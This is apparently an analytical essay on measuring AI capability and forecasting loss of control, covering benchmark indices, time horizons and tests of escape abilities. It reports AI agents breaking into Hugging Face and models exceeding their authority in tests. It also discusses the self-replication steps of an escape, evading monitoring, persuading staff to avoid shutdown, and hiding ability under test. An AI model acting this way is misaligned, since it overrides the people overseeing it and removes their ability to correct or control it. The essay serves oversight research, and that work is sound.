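The values up to Claude Fable 5 come from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began to release Astra. Epoch AI scored Astra separately. It recalculates the whole index when it adds results, so older values can shift slightly.

The rise sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Until early 2025, the best models of the older kind gained about 6 points a year. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since the first arrived in September 2024. Extending the older trend to September 2026 would have predicted about 145, some 22 points below Astra. Extending the newer trend from June came much closer, predicting 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% chance of a value between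 162.0 and 170.8.

The index also shows that scale involves more than a model's size. Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, scored 98.4 with 7 billion parameters and 113.6 with 70 billion. Nine months later, Meta's Llama 3 scored 116.3 with 8 billion. Meta had trained this model on about seven times as much text as the largest Llama 2, so training the two took roughly the same computing power. This is why Hoffmann's formula includes the amount of text, although the quality of the text and the training method also matter.

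### What the units mean

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, each 10-point rise multiplies the odds of a correct answer on our example benchmark by e, or about 2.7. But researchers chose that formula for its simplicity. Stretching the top of the scale and altering the curve to match would fit the data just as well and keep the models in the same order, but it would turn a straight trend into an accelerating one.

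A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes this objection and compares the index with IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. The disagreement between mercury and water thermometers raised the same problem. The index can support the claim that models improved faster after September 2024, since Epoch AI measured both periods in the same units, but it can't show how fast "intelligence" itself grew.

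The index also doesn't show whether machines have overtaken people. It ranks benchmarks by how hard they are for AI models, and the order would be different for people. GPT-5, for example, was good at mathematics but could not store new memories. The formula would give a score to a person who took all 41 benchmarks, but that score could be a poor guide to which tests they would pass. Step 1 of the argument requires placing models and people on the same line, and the evidence for a common factor among models does not show that this can be done.

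Epoch AI warns that the index may also give a highly specialised model a low score even if the model is very capable in its own field. DeepSeek Coder, a programming model with 33 billion parameters, scored 95.6, about the same as a general model with 7 billion parameters released about eight months earlier. Like universal intelligence, the index would therefore give operators little warning of a system that specialised in breaking into computers.

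### Why one number fits so well

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after the general component is removed. The general component captured about half of the variation, less than in most of the studies above. The second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored higher on it for doing well at operating a computer and at long tasks, and lower for doing well at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised this pattern as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Four of the five models that scored lowest on this component were from OpenAI's GPT family.

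Ho and colleagues found something similar when they compared their formula's predictions with actual scores. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. These departures from a strong common pattern are modest, but they match what the companies have tried to build.

The analyst at Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common pattern. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they invest in all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Claude's pattern is slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and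 Claude didn't also become exceptional at mathematics. Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if all abilities improved together anyway.

A similar pattern appears at the Olympics, where countries that win many medals in swimming also tend to win many in athletics and cycling. This need not reflect a single sporting ability, because a large, rich country can pay for good coaches in every sport. Someone could still predict a country's cycling results quite well from its swimming results, but the prediction would fail if the country cut its cycling budget.

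The difference matters for control because, in the deep world, training a model to be better at mathematics also makes it better at finding flaws in software, and perhaps at noticing when it is being tested, whether or not the company wants these abilities. In the contingent world, abilities that nobody pays for should lag behind. That would be only partly reassuring, because companies do pay for programming, planning and computer use, and an escape would need all three.

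Shared training data could also produce a common factor. Developers train their models on overlapping text from the internet, so the models may have learned the same subjects and have the same gaps. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or mostly achievement, meaning what the models have learned. The answer matters little for forecasting the abilities of the next model that a company trains in the same way, but it matters a lot for forecasting those of a new kind of system, or performance on tasks that the shared text hardly mentions.

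Another objection is that people choose the benchmarks. They prefer tasks whose answers are easy to mark, and seldom test work that takes months or has no agreed result. Epoch AI tries to use diverse and economically valuable benchmarks, but can only choose from those that exist. There is also some bias in the other direction, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract attention, as ARC-AGI-3 did. These benchmarks help show where the common pattern fails.

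Developers may also train their models towards well-known tests, which would raise the scores without raising the abilities behind them. Epoch AI accepts that this can make the index too high for some models, and sees some evidence that it happens more with models that anyone can download. It runs many tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, so companies can't report only their best scores. But a model trained towards a test will still score well on it, no matter who runs the test.

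### Results that would count against a general factor

If AI abilities share a general factor, a model's index score should help predict how well it does on tasks that nobody had in mind when building either the index or the model. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that the models have not seen in training. The test should compare models released within a few months of each other, so that differences in release date don't explain the result. If models with higher index scores did no better on a range of such benchmarks, that would be strong evidence against a general factor. One failure would not be enough, because a general factor is compatible with some exceptions.

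It is hard to know which tasks count as unusual, because companies don't publish everything they train on. In at least one suggestive case, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out in the same month with almost the same index score (161.1 and 161.6), but Opus scored nearly four times as much on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap came from how the test handled the models' memory, so the case is a reason to be careful about relying on the index for unfamiliar tasks, more than a refutation of the index.

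An experiment would be more decisive than more correlations. A developer could train several copies of one model, each on a different subject, and test every copy on all the subjects. If the abilities share a deep cause, the copy trained on mathematics should also improve at programming and at less related tasks, such as persuasion. If each copy improved only at its own subject, or got worse at the others, the common factor would mostly reflect how companies spend their money. Burnell's finding that training models to follow instructions went with better reasoning and worse text prediction hints at the second outcome, but those models came from different companies and differed in other ways too.

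Operators need a narrower version of the same test, one that checks whether the index predicts the abilities an escape would require, such as evading monitoring or copying software to a new machine, among models of the same age. If it does, a rising index would be a reason to tighten precautions even before anyone had tested for those abilities. If it doesn't, a low or slowly rising index would not justify relaxing precautions.

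## Replacing "intelligence" with specific abilities, power or outcomes

Operators who doubt that an intelligence index predicts the abilities an AI would need to escape can test for those abilities directly. Several people have also tried to restate the whole argument about losing control without using the word "intelligence". If the argument still works, critics who call the word undefined have found a fault only in the argument's wording.

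### Turing's substitute question

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) made the best-known substitution of this kind, replacing the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. Turing argued that if the meaning of "think" depended on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could settle the original question, which he called absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

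Whether a computer can pass as human in conversation is much easier to test than whether it can think. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. The date and percentage make this prediction possible to disprove, unlike the prediction that machines will one day think.

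Turing believed the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he admitted that people couldn't abandon it altogether, because they would disagree about whether his imitation game was a fair substitute. He also thought there was a very strong objection to the game, which was that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but lose because it was so unlike human thought. He replied only that a machine that played well would not raise this problem.

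The game can also hide abilities. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. The mistake may be deliberate, since Turing notes that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would quickly give away a man pretending to be a machine. A machine trying to pass for a person would have to calculate badly on purpose, and the interrogator would never find out how well it could calculate. Because a substitute for "intelligence" has to suit the reason for asking, the game is a poor one for finding out what a machine could do to a server, though it is a reasonable one for asking whether machines can think.

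### An explosion without intelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) looks for a substitute for intelligence that would preserve Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. He first states the argument in the usual way, assuming that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and then shows how to do without that assumption.

Chalmers's version needs two abilities, G and H. Systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. H is an ability that people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. In Good's argument, intelligence was both G and H. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have themselves, then G will grow enormously and H will grow with it, unless something intervenes.

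Suppose the best human programmers score 100 on some measure and can build a system that scores 110. If the ability to build programmers rises in proportion, that system can build one that scores 121, which can build one that scores about 133. After 49 generations, the score is more than a hundred times the original. Chalmers lists several things that could stop this, such as a war or a shortage of resources. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines won't want to continue.

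Whether ability rises "in proportion" depends on the units. Imagine programs that score 2, 4, 8 and 16, where each one built the next. Each program built one with twice its own score, so the ability to build rises exactly in proportion. If we record the base-2 logarithms of the scores instead, the same programs score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rule now fails, because the program at 1 built one with twice its score, but the program at 3 built one with only a third more. Chalmers accepts that almost any measure for which the argument works has a rescaled version for which it doesn't, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of how intelligent a system is. He needs some such restriction for programming ability too. Replacing the word "intelligence" therefore doesn't remove the need for evenly spaced units, which early thermometer makers also struggled to meet.

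The logic also doesn't show that any real ability amplifies itself in this way. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on assumptions about growth that they haven't supported well enough. This disagreement is about evidence, so no definition of "programming ability" would settle it.

The connection between G and H is just as uncertain. Chalmers says people care about this kind of explosion because of abilities such as doing science, making weapons or taking over the world, and that each may or may not rise with programming ability. He weakens the requirement in two ways. The connection has to hold only for some type of system that people or machines could build, and G has to go only with the ability to *create* systems that have H. A program that is bad at persuading people might still be able to write one that is good at it. An operator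 who tested only the first program's persuasiveness would then underestimate the risk.

Even if Chalmers is right, his argument supports only step 1, that machines will exceed people. It doesn't establish whether a machine that is very good at programming would win a conflict with the people who run the data centre.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) restates the whole argument, including the parts about conflict and aims. It uses "intelligence" as a convenient label for a loose group of abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating, and says that readers who dislike the label can use the list instead. The argument itself depends on three properties.

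A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military or political strategy. This standard is much easier to meet than superintelligence because the system doesn't have to be good at everything. The system can also consist of many smaller systems working together.

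*Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaZero qualifies because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. A thermostat doesn't qualify, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it chose the plan to further an objective of its own.

A system has *strategic awareness* if it plans using a model of the world that covers the effects of gaining and keeping power. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

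With these properties, the four-step argument becomes:

1. Companies will be able to build systems with all three properties, and will have reasons to do so.
2. Such a system could gain power and keep it, even against people who were trying to stop it.
3. Because of faults in their objectives, some of these systems will seek power in ways that nobody intended.
4. So operators may lose control of them.

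None of these steps involves ranking minds on a single scale. Carlsmith's own version has six premises and goes further than step 4, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity by 2070. He put the probability of such a catastrophe at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls such estimates highly unstable.

The new wording also changes Müller and Cannon's objection that "intelligence" has two senses. Their example of a brilliant player that threatens nobody is AlphaZero, which in Carlsmith's terms can plan but has no strategic awareness. Strategic awareness is now a separate property in the argument, so the argument no longer depends on treating skill at chess and understanding of the world as the same thing. Müller and Cannon could still ask why a system that understands what people are and how they use power would never question its own objective.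 This is the more interesting part of their objection, and it doesn't depend on the word "intelligence".

Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability partly builds in power, much as "steering" does in Yudkowsky and Soares's account of intelligence, but this doesn't make step 2 true by definition. A system could outperform every human hacker and still lose to operators who had physical access to the hardware and plenty of warning. Carlsmith says that some systems that meet his definition might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He was looking for something close to a necessary condition for danger. He has never heard of a good threshold of ability that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists.

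It is also uncertain whether companies need systems with all three properties. Carlsmith notes that translating languages or classifying proteins doesn't seem to require planning or any understanding of power, and that factories often do well with specialised machines. But planning is useful for many tasks people want to automate, and training may produce it even if a developer could in principle have built a system without it.

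*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's claims and lists situational awareness as a precondition in the argument for existential risk. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which could make tests of the other properties less reliable.

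One could also drop planning and objectives, leaving only outcomes. The official definitions of loss of control do this when they describe what has happened to the operators without specifying what kind of mind caused it. Carlsmith considers this option but points out that one still has to explain why to expect the outcome. Similarly, an insurer can define a burst pipe by the water on the floor, but has to know about frost and old plumbing to predict which houses will have one.

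### Testing for the parts of an escape

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, already tracks specific abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes loss of control as hypothetical but potentially catastrophic, and says that one of AISI's priorities is to track the abilities an AI system would need to escape control.

One of these is self-replication, in which a model makes copies of itself that can spread across the internet. AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, divides the task into four parts and tests each separately. The model has to obtain its own weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model), install itself on a new computer, acquire money or computing power to run there, and keep its access without coming back under human control.

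Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The tests used simplified, controlled settings, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. AISI also had no evidence that models had spontaneously tried to replicate. Saying only that models have become more intelligent would not distinguish these findings about ability, opportunity and tendency. AISI's RepliBench results for the five strongest models date from the third quarter of 2025, so they don't show what 2026 models can do.

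A model that averages 60% across the four parts of an escape could be much less likely to complete all of them. Suppose it succeeds at the parts 90%, 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. If the parts are independent, it gets through all four only about 4% of the time. But a model might try more than once, and at 4% per attempt, fifty independent attempts would give it an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Operators would therefore want to know two things that the average doesn't show: which part the model is worst at, and whether they would notice a failed attempt.

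AISI compares other abilities with human experience. According to AISI, models in 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that typically require an expert with ten years or more. The share of hour-long software tasks that models completed also rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of tasks models could complete in a narrow set of cyber tests was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, these comparisons put machines and people on the same scale, but only for one kind of work at a time.

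Developers use specific abilities to decide when to take precautions. OpenAI's safety framework has a threshold called "Critical" for cyber ability, and in September 2026 the company said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach it. OpenAI didn't have to decide how intelligent Astra is to make that judgement. Reaching the threshold also doesn't show that Astra would try to escape. In OpenAI's own test of whether models exceed their authority, Astra did so less often than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol.

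Carlsmith's doubt about thresholds applies here too. If a company sets the thresholds low, it will take expensive precautions with many systems that turn out to be harmless. If it sets them high, it may miss a system that falls slightly below the thresholds for hacking and persuasion but is dangerous because it is good at both.

### From intelligence to power

In the arguments covered so far, dropping the word "intelligence" leaves the worry about AI escaping human control mostly intact. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), shift attention from intelligence to power and conclude that control is a more tractable problem.

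Grace sees no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh every disadvantage in resources. Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn something like $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far too small an advantage to let them take over. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI system may have none of these. For example, if a company rents out a system's work, the company gets the fee.

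Grace also thinks people often compare AI agents with the wrong opponents. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an AI image generator. Likewise, operators who face a capable agent will have capable software of their own. She expects the agent to keep its advantage in fast-moving situations but lose much of it on large, slow projects. This is only partly comforting, because a break-in can be very fast.

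Grace's most awkward question for defenders of the argument is why it doesn't also apply to corporations. A corporation pursues goals, can do things that no individual can, seeks power, and often has goals that differ from what is good for people. Yet most people don't expect corporations to end civilisation. Carlsmith's partial answer is that corporations consist of people and so remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values. Defenders would then have to argue that this is the difference that matters, and say how much it matters, because greater ability alone is not enough to support their conclusion.

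The computer scientist Davis (2014) makes a similar complaint about power in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom noted that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular increase in power. Davis replies that the much larger increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't run their lives.

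Davis also doubts that a faster machine would be much more powerful. A machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can, if somebody is willing to wait ten times as long. He thinks people could keep control with ordinary engineering. They could leave power grids and nuclear weapons to conventional programs that they understand well. They could also fit any robot that might resist a shutdown with an internal device that cuts the power on a signal and that the robot can't reach.

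Rob Bensinger answered him in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He says Bostrom never claimed that more intelligence always brings a matching increase in power, and that the claim would be trivial if "intelligence" simply meant a kind of power. He finds Chalmers's version of the argument, which uses programming ability in place of intelligence, more plausible than Bostrom's. This version does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. The questions are whether improvements in programming ability would speed up further improvements, whether other abilities would rise too, and how quickly.

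His reply about speed is stronger. If a group of AI scientists could think a million times faster than people, they would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. Bostrom argued that a speed-up of this size is physically possible, though that doesn't mean anyone will achieve it. No difference this large exists among elephants and mice. MIRI concedes that thinking is not always the slowest step. If a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, the AI scientists will have to wait for it to be built, and people will have more time to notice what the AIs are doing.

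Speed may decide a conflict even though, as Davis rightly says, a slower machine can eventually do the same work. Suppose a break-in would take a human hacker ten hours, and a security team needs two hours to notice it. The team would catch the human, but a machine that works ten times as fast would finish in one hour, before the team notices. The security team could also use fast software of its own, as Grace suggests, so the outcome depends on the difference in speed between the two sides.

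Davis's internal switch is a good precaution for a robot. It would do little against a program that had copied itself to another company's computers, which is one reason AISI tests for self-replication. The switch works only if the system lacks the ability or the opportunity to copy itself, and operators can check for both.

Talking about power instead of intelligence makes it clearer that people grant AI systems much of the power they have. Operators can withhold money, accounts and access to other machines, though companies have commercial reasons to grant a great deal. Systems can also take access that nobody granted, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Whether control is tractable depends on how well operators can withhold access and stop systems from taking it, and nobody can establish that by arguing about what words mean.

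"Power" isn't a precise word either. Grace says that "power" and "control" are both vague, and that one side can gain control without the other losing any. A company that lets an AI system run its warehouse may know far better than before where everything is, but be unable to ship a parcel if it turns the system off. It is hard to say whether the company has gained or lost control. Someone who rejects "intelligence" because it lacks units should be equally cautious about forecasts of how much power AI systems will have.

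### Missing abilities and unexpected combinations

Tests of specific abilities are easier to interpret than claims about intelligence, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. The four parts of RepliBench describe a system that leaves its operators' computers. A system that stayed on those computers, hid what it was doing and persuaded an employee not to turn it off would need at most the last of the four, so its operators could lose control of it even if it scored zero on the other three.

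One ability can also make up for the lack of another. A model that can't pass an identity check to open an account might pay a person to open one. Multiplying success rates would then underestimate the model's chances, because the calculation assumes that failing one part ends the attempt. In other cases it would overestimate them, because a model that can do each part in a fresh test may lose track of its plan when doing them all in a row. The best remedy is to test whole tasks as well as parts, in conditions close to those the system will run in. Operators would also have to test groups of models together, because a collection of systems can have what Carlsmith calls advanced capability even when no member has it alone.

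Nobody can test every combination, so evaluators sometimes have to predict an ability they haven't measured from ones they have. This requires assuming that the abilities rise together, which brings back something like general intelligence. Chalmers needed the same connection between G and H, and he calls its extent an open question.

Suppose a tested ability and an untested one correlate at 0.7 across models, roughly the average that Krakauer found among five benchmarks after removing the trend over time. If both follow a bell curve, a model two standard deviations above average on the tested ability will, on average, be 1.4 above on the untested one. But 95% of such models will fall anywhere between about average and 2.8 standard deviations above it. The test therefore gives the evaluator some information, but not enough to rule out a dangerous ability or to be confident that the model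 has one. An escape might also require abilities that are less closely related than these five academic benchmarks.

In a passage that MIRI quotes, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455. He says we would have no idea what it could do, since it might contain only special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. Bensinger agrees, but he still wants to keep words like "intelligence" for rough hypotheses. He compares these to a Sumerian merchant predicting, soon after the invention of writing, that society's "knowledge level" would rise faster and faster. "Knowledge level" would have covered many different things, and the merchant could not have said which discoveries people would make, but he would still have had a better idea of the future than someone who expected nothing to change.

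A general score is most useful to operators for deciding what to test next. If a new model scores far above its predecessor on programming and mathematics, they have a reason to test its skill at persuasion and at evading monitoring before release, even if the previous model was poor at both. Once they have those results, they no longer need the general score to estimate these skills.

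## Whether the step from today's systems to loss of control can be forecast

Operators can test the system they have, but to prepare for the next few they need a forecast. That requires knowing how capable today's systems are, how fast their capability is growing, and how much a system needs before it can escape. Researchers measure the first two, with difficulty. Sceptics say that nobody knows the third, and some doubt that progress so far has brought systems any closer to that level.

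### The first-step fallacy

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell criticises the idea that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. People have hailed narrow successes such as Deep Blue's chess, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that researchers have been inching towards AI since their earliest programs, so that any improvement, "no matter how trivial", counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is on its way to the moon.

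Monkeys trying to reach the moon by climbing trees might make steady progress, each generation climbing a taller tree than the last, until they reached the height of the tallest trees, at about a hundred metres. Dreyfus thought that AI researchers kept running into a similar limit, the difficulty of giving machines common sense.

We can see the monkeys' mistake because we know how tall trees grow and how far away the moon is. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for AI. That is a good reason to distrust both anyone who names the year in which operators will lose control and anyone who is sure it is a century away.

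The fallacy is easiest to commit when each success comes from a different program, as with Deep Blue and Watson. Since Mitchell wrote, single models have improved at many tasks together, so a gain on one test is now some evidence of gains on others. But most of those tests have answers that are easy to mark, and the abilities the models still lack may lie in work that is harder to judge. A system might also be able to escape without general intelligence.

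### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Older tests were of little use for tracking long trends, because models soon got nearly everything right and researchers had to switch to harder ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this problem by combining three sets of tasks and measuring them all by the time a skilled person needs. The tasks range from single steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

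METR finds that time by having people with the right expertise do the tasks. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that, for one task, experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to write software that matches payments across currencies and time zones without counting any twice. He thinks human time is the wrong way to measure difficulty for a machine. His doubt is reasonable, since long division is no harder than short division for a pocket calculator. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed on its tasks.

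AI models then attempt the same tasks. They succeed less often as the human time increases, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write it is:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%.

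The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's first published horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.58. The curve then predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete about a third of tasks that take a person 16 hours. Its horizon would be about seven seconds at 99% success and about 200 hours at 10%. These last two estimates are too far from the data to be reliable, but they show how much the horizon depends on the success rate chosen.

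A five-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that would take a skilled person five hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for five hours or can replace a person for an afternoon. A company that wants payment software would care about a much higher success rate, while an operator worried about escape might care about a lower one, because a system that can try repeatedly without anyone noticing needs to succeed only once.

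### The trend, and how far to trust it

METR (2026) revised its estimates in January using a larger set of 228 tasks. The table's values for GPT-3.5, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
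| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview came next, at roughly 16 hours. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes that this is at the upper edge of what METR's tasks can measure, and that METR calls results at that level noisy. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail very few. METR also did not consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

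The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the start date and the choice of tasks. METR found that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With the older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131. Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%.

Human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. If the estimates for long tasks are all too high by the same factor, recent horizons are also too high, and the trend looks steeper than it is.

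Equal steps in time horizon are also not always equal steps in difficulty, a problem with units like the one with mercury and water thermometers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in those years took less improvement than the chart suggests. Beyond 30 minutes the relationship is close to METR's assumption, so the problem matters less for extending the recent trend.

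Suppose that a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Starting from 12 hours, the number of doublings is log₂(167 ÷ 12), or about 3.8. The wait from February 2026 then depends on the doubling time, and on where in its interval the true value for Opus 4.6 lies:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 196 days each |
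|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 2 years |
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 15 months | 20 months | 2.7 years |

With the middle estimate of 12 hours, the date falls between January 2027 and early 2028. Allowing for both kinds of uncertainty, the range runs from the summer of 2026 to late 2028. That is wide for a company planning its security, but much narrower than "within a year or never". The forecast is only for success on METR's tasks, and requiring 80% success would make the date later.

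### Test tasks and real work

METR lists several ways its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes the list. A computer can mark every task. No task involves other agents, few require a model to use limited resources efficiently, and very few penalize mistakes. An escape would differ from the tests in most of these ways. The operators would be other agents, working against the system, and a single mistake might alert them. A model with a month-long horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a much shorter one for escaping people who are watching it.

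Figures from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmark extrapolations and AI agents' performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives roughly nine and six hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers, and somebody who knows a particular piece of software might finish up to ten times faster.

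A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If each takes four months, real work would catch up with today's benchmark figure in less than two years. Naam argues that it isn't catching up, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming dependable at easy ones. That is a problem for a company that wants reliable staff, but it offers little reassurance to an operator worried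 that a break-in might succeed by luck.

The type of work matters as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, presents new results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

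The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar result from July. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per attempt on speeding up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had already worked on for two years. The best model, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, while people had needed about $2,500 for each 1%. The model was competitive with people on small budgets but fell behind as the budget grew. These results give Dreyfus some support. The trend in programming ability could continue for years without producing a machine that can run a research project, or a long campaign against its operators, if judgement doesn't improve too.

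### The missing threshold

Even a perfect trend line gives a date only if the forecaster also chooses the level it must reach. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses METR's horizon to predict when a company would rather give up all its human software engineers than stop using AI to program. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the 80% horizon such a system would need from three years to one, without any new measurement of that threshold. With a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

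In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, and that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. Suppose the horizon doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first four doublings take just under 14 months, compared with 16 at a steady rate, and noisy data could easily hide that difference. But the accelerating trend reaches an infinite horizon in 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40, while the steady trend never reaches one.

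Those forecasts were about replacing programmers. Nobody has proposed a horizon at which operators would lose control of a system, and there may be no single one, because it would depend on what the operators do. A month-long horizon might be more than enough for a system to escape a company that never checks its logs, but far too short to escape one that physically disconnects the machine.

### The record of the forecasts

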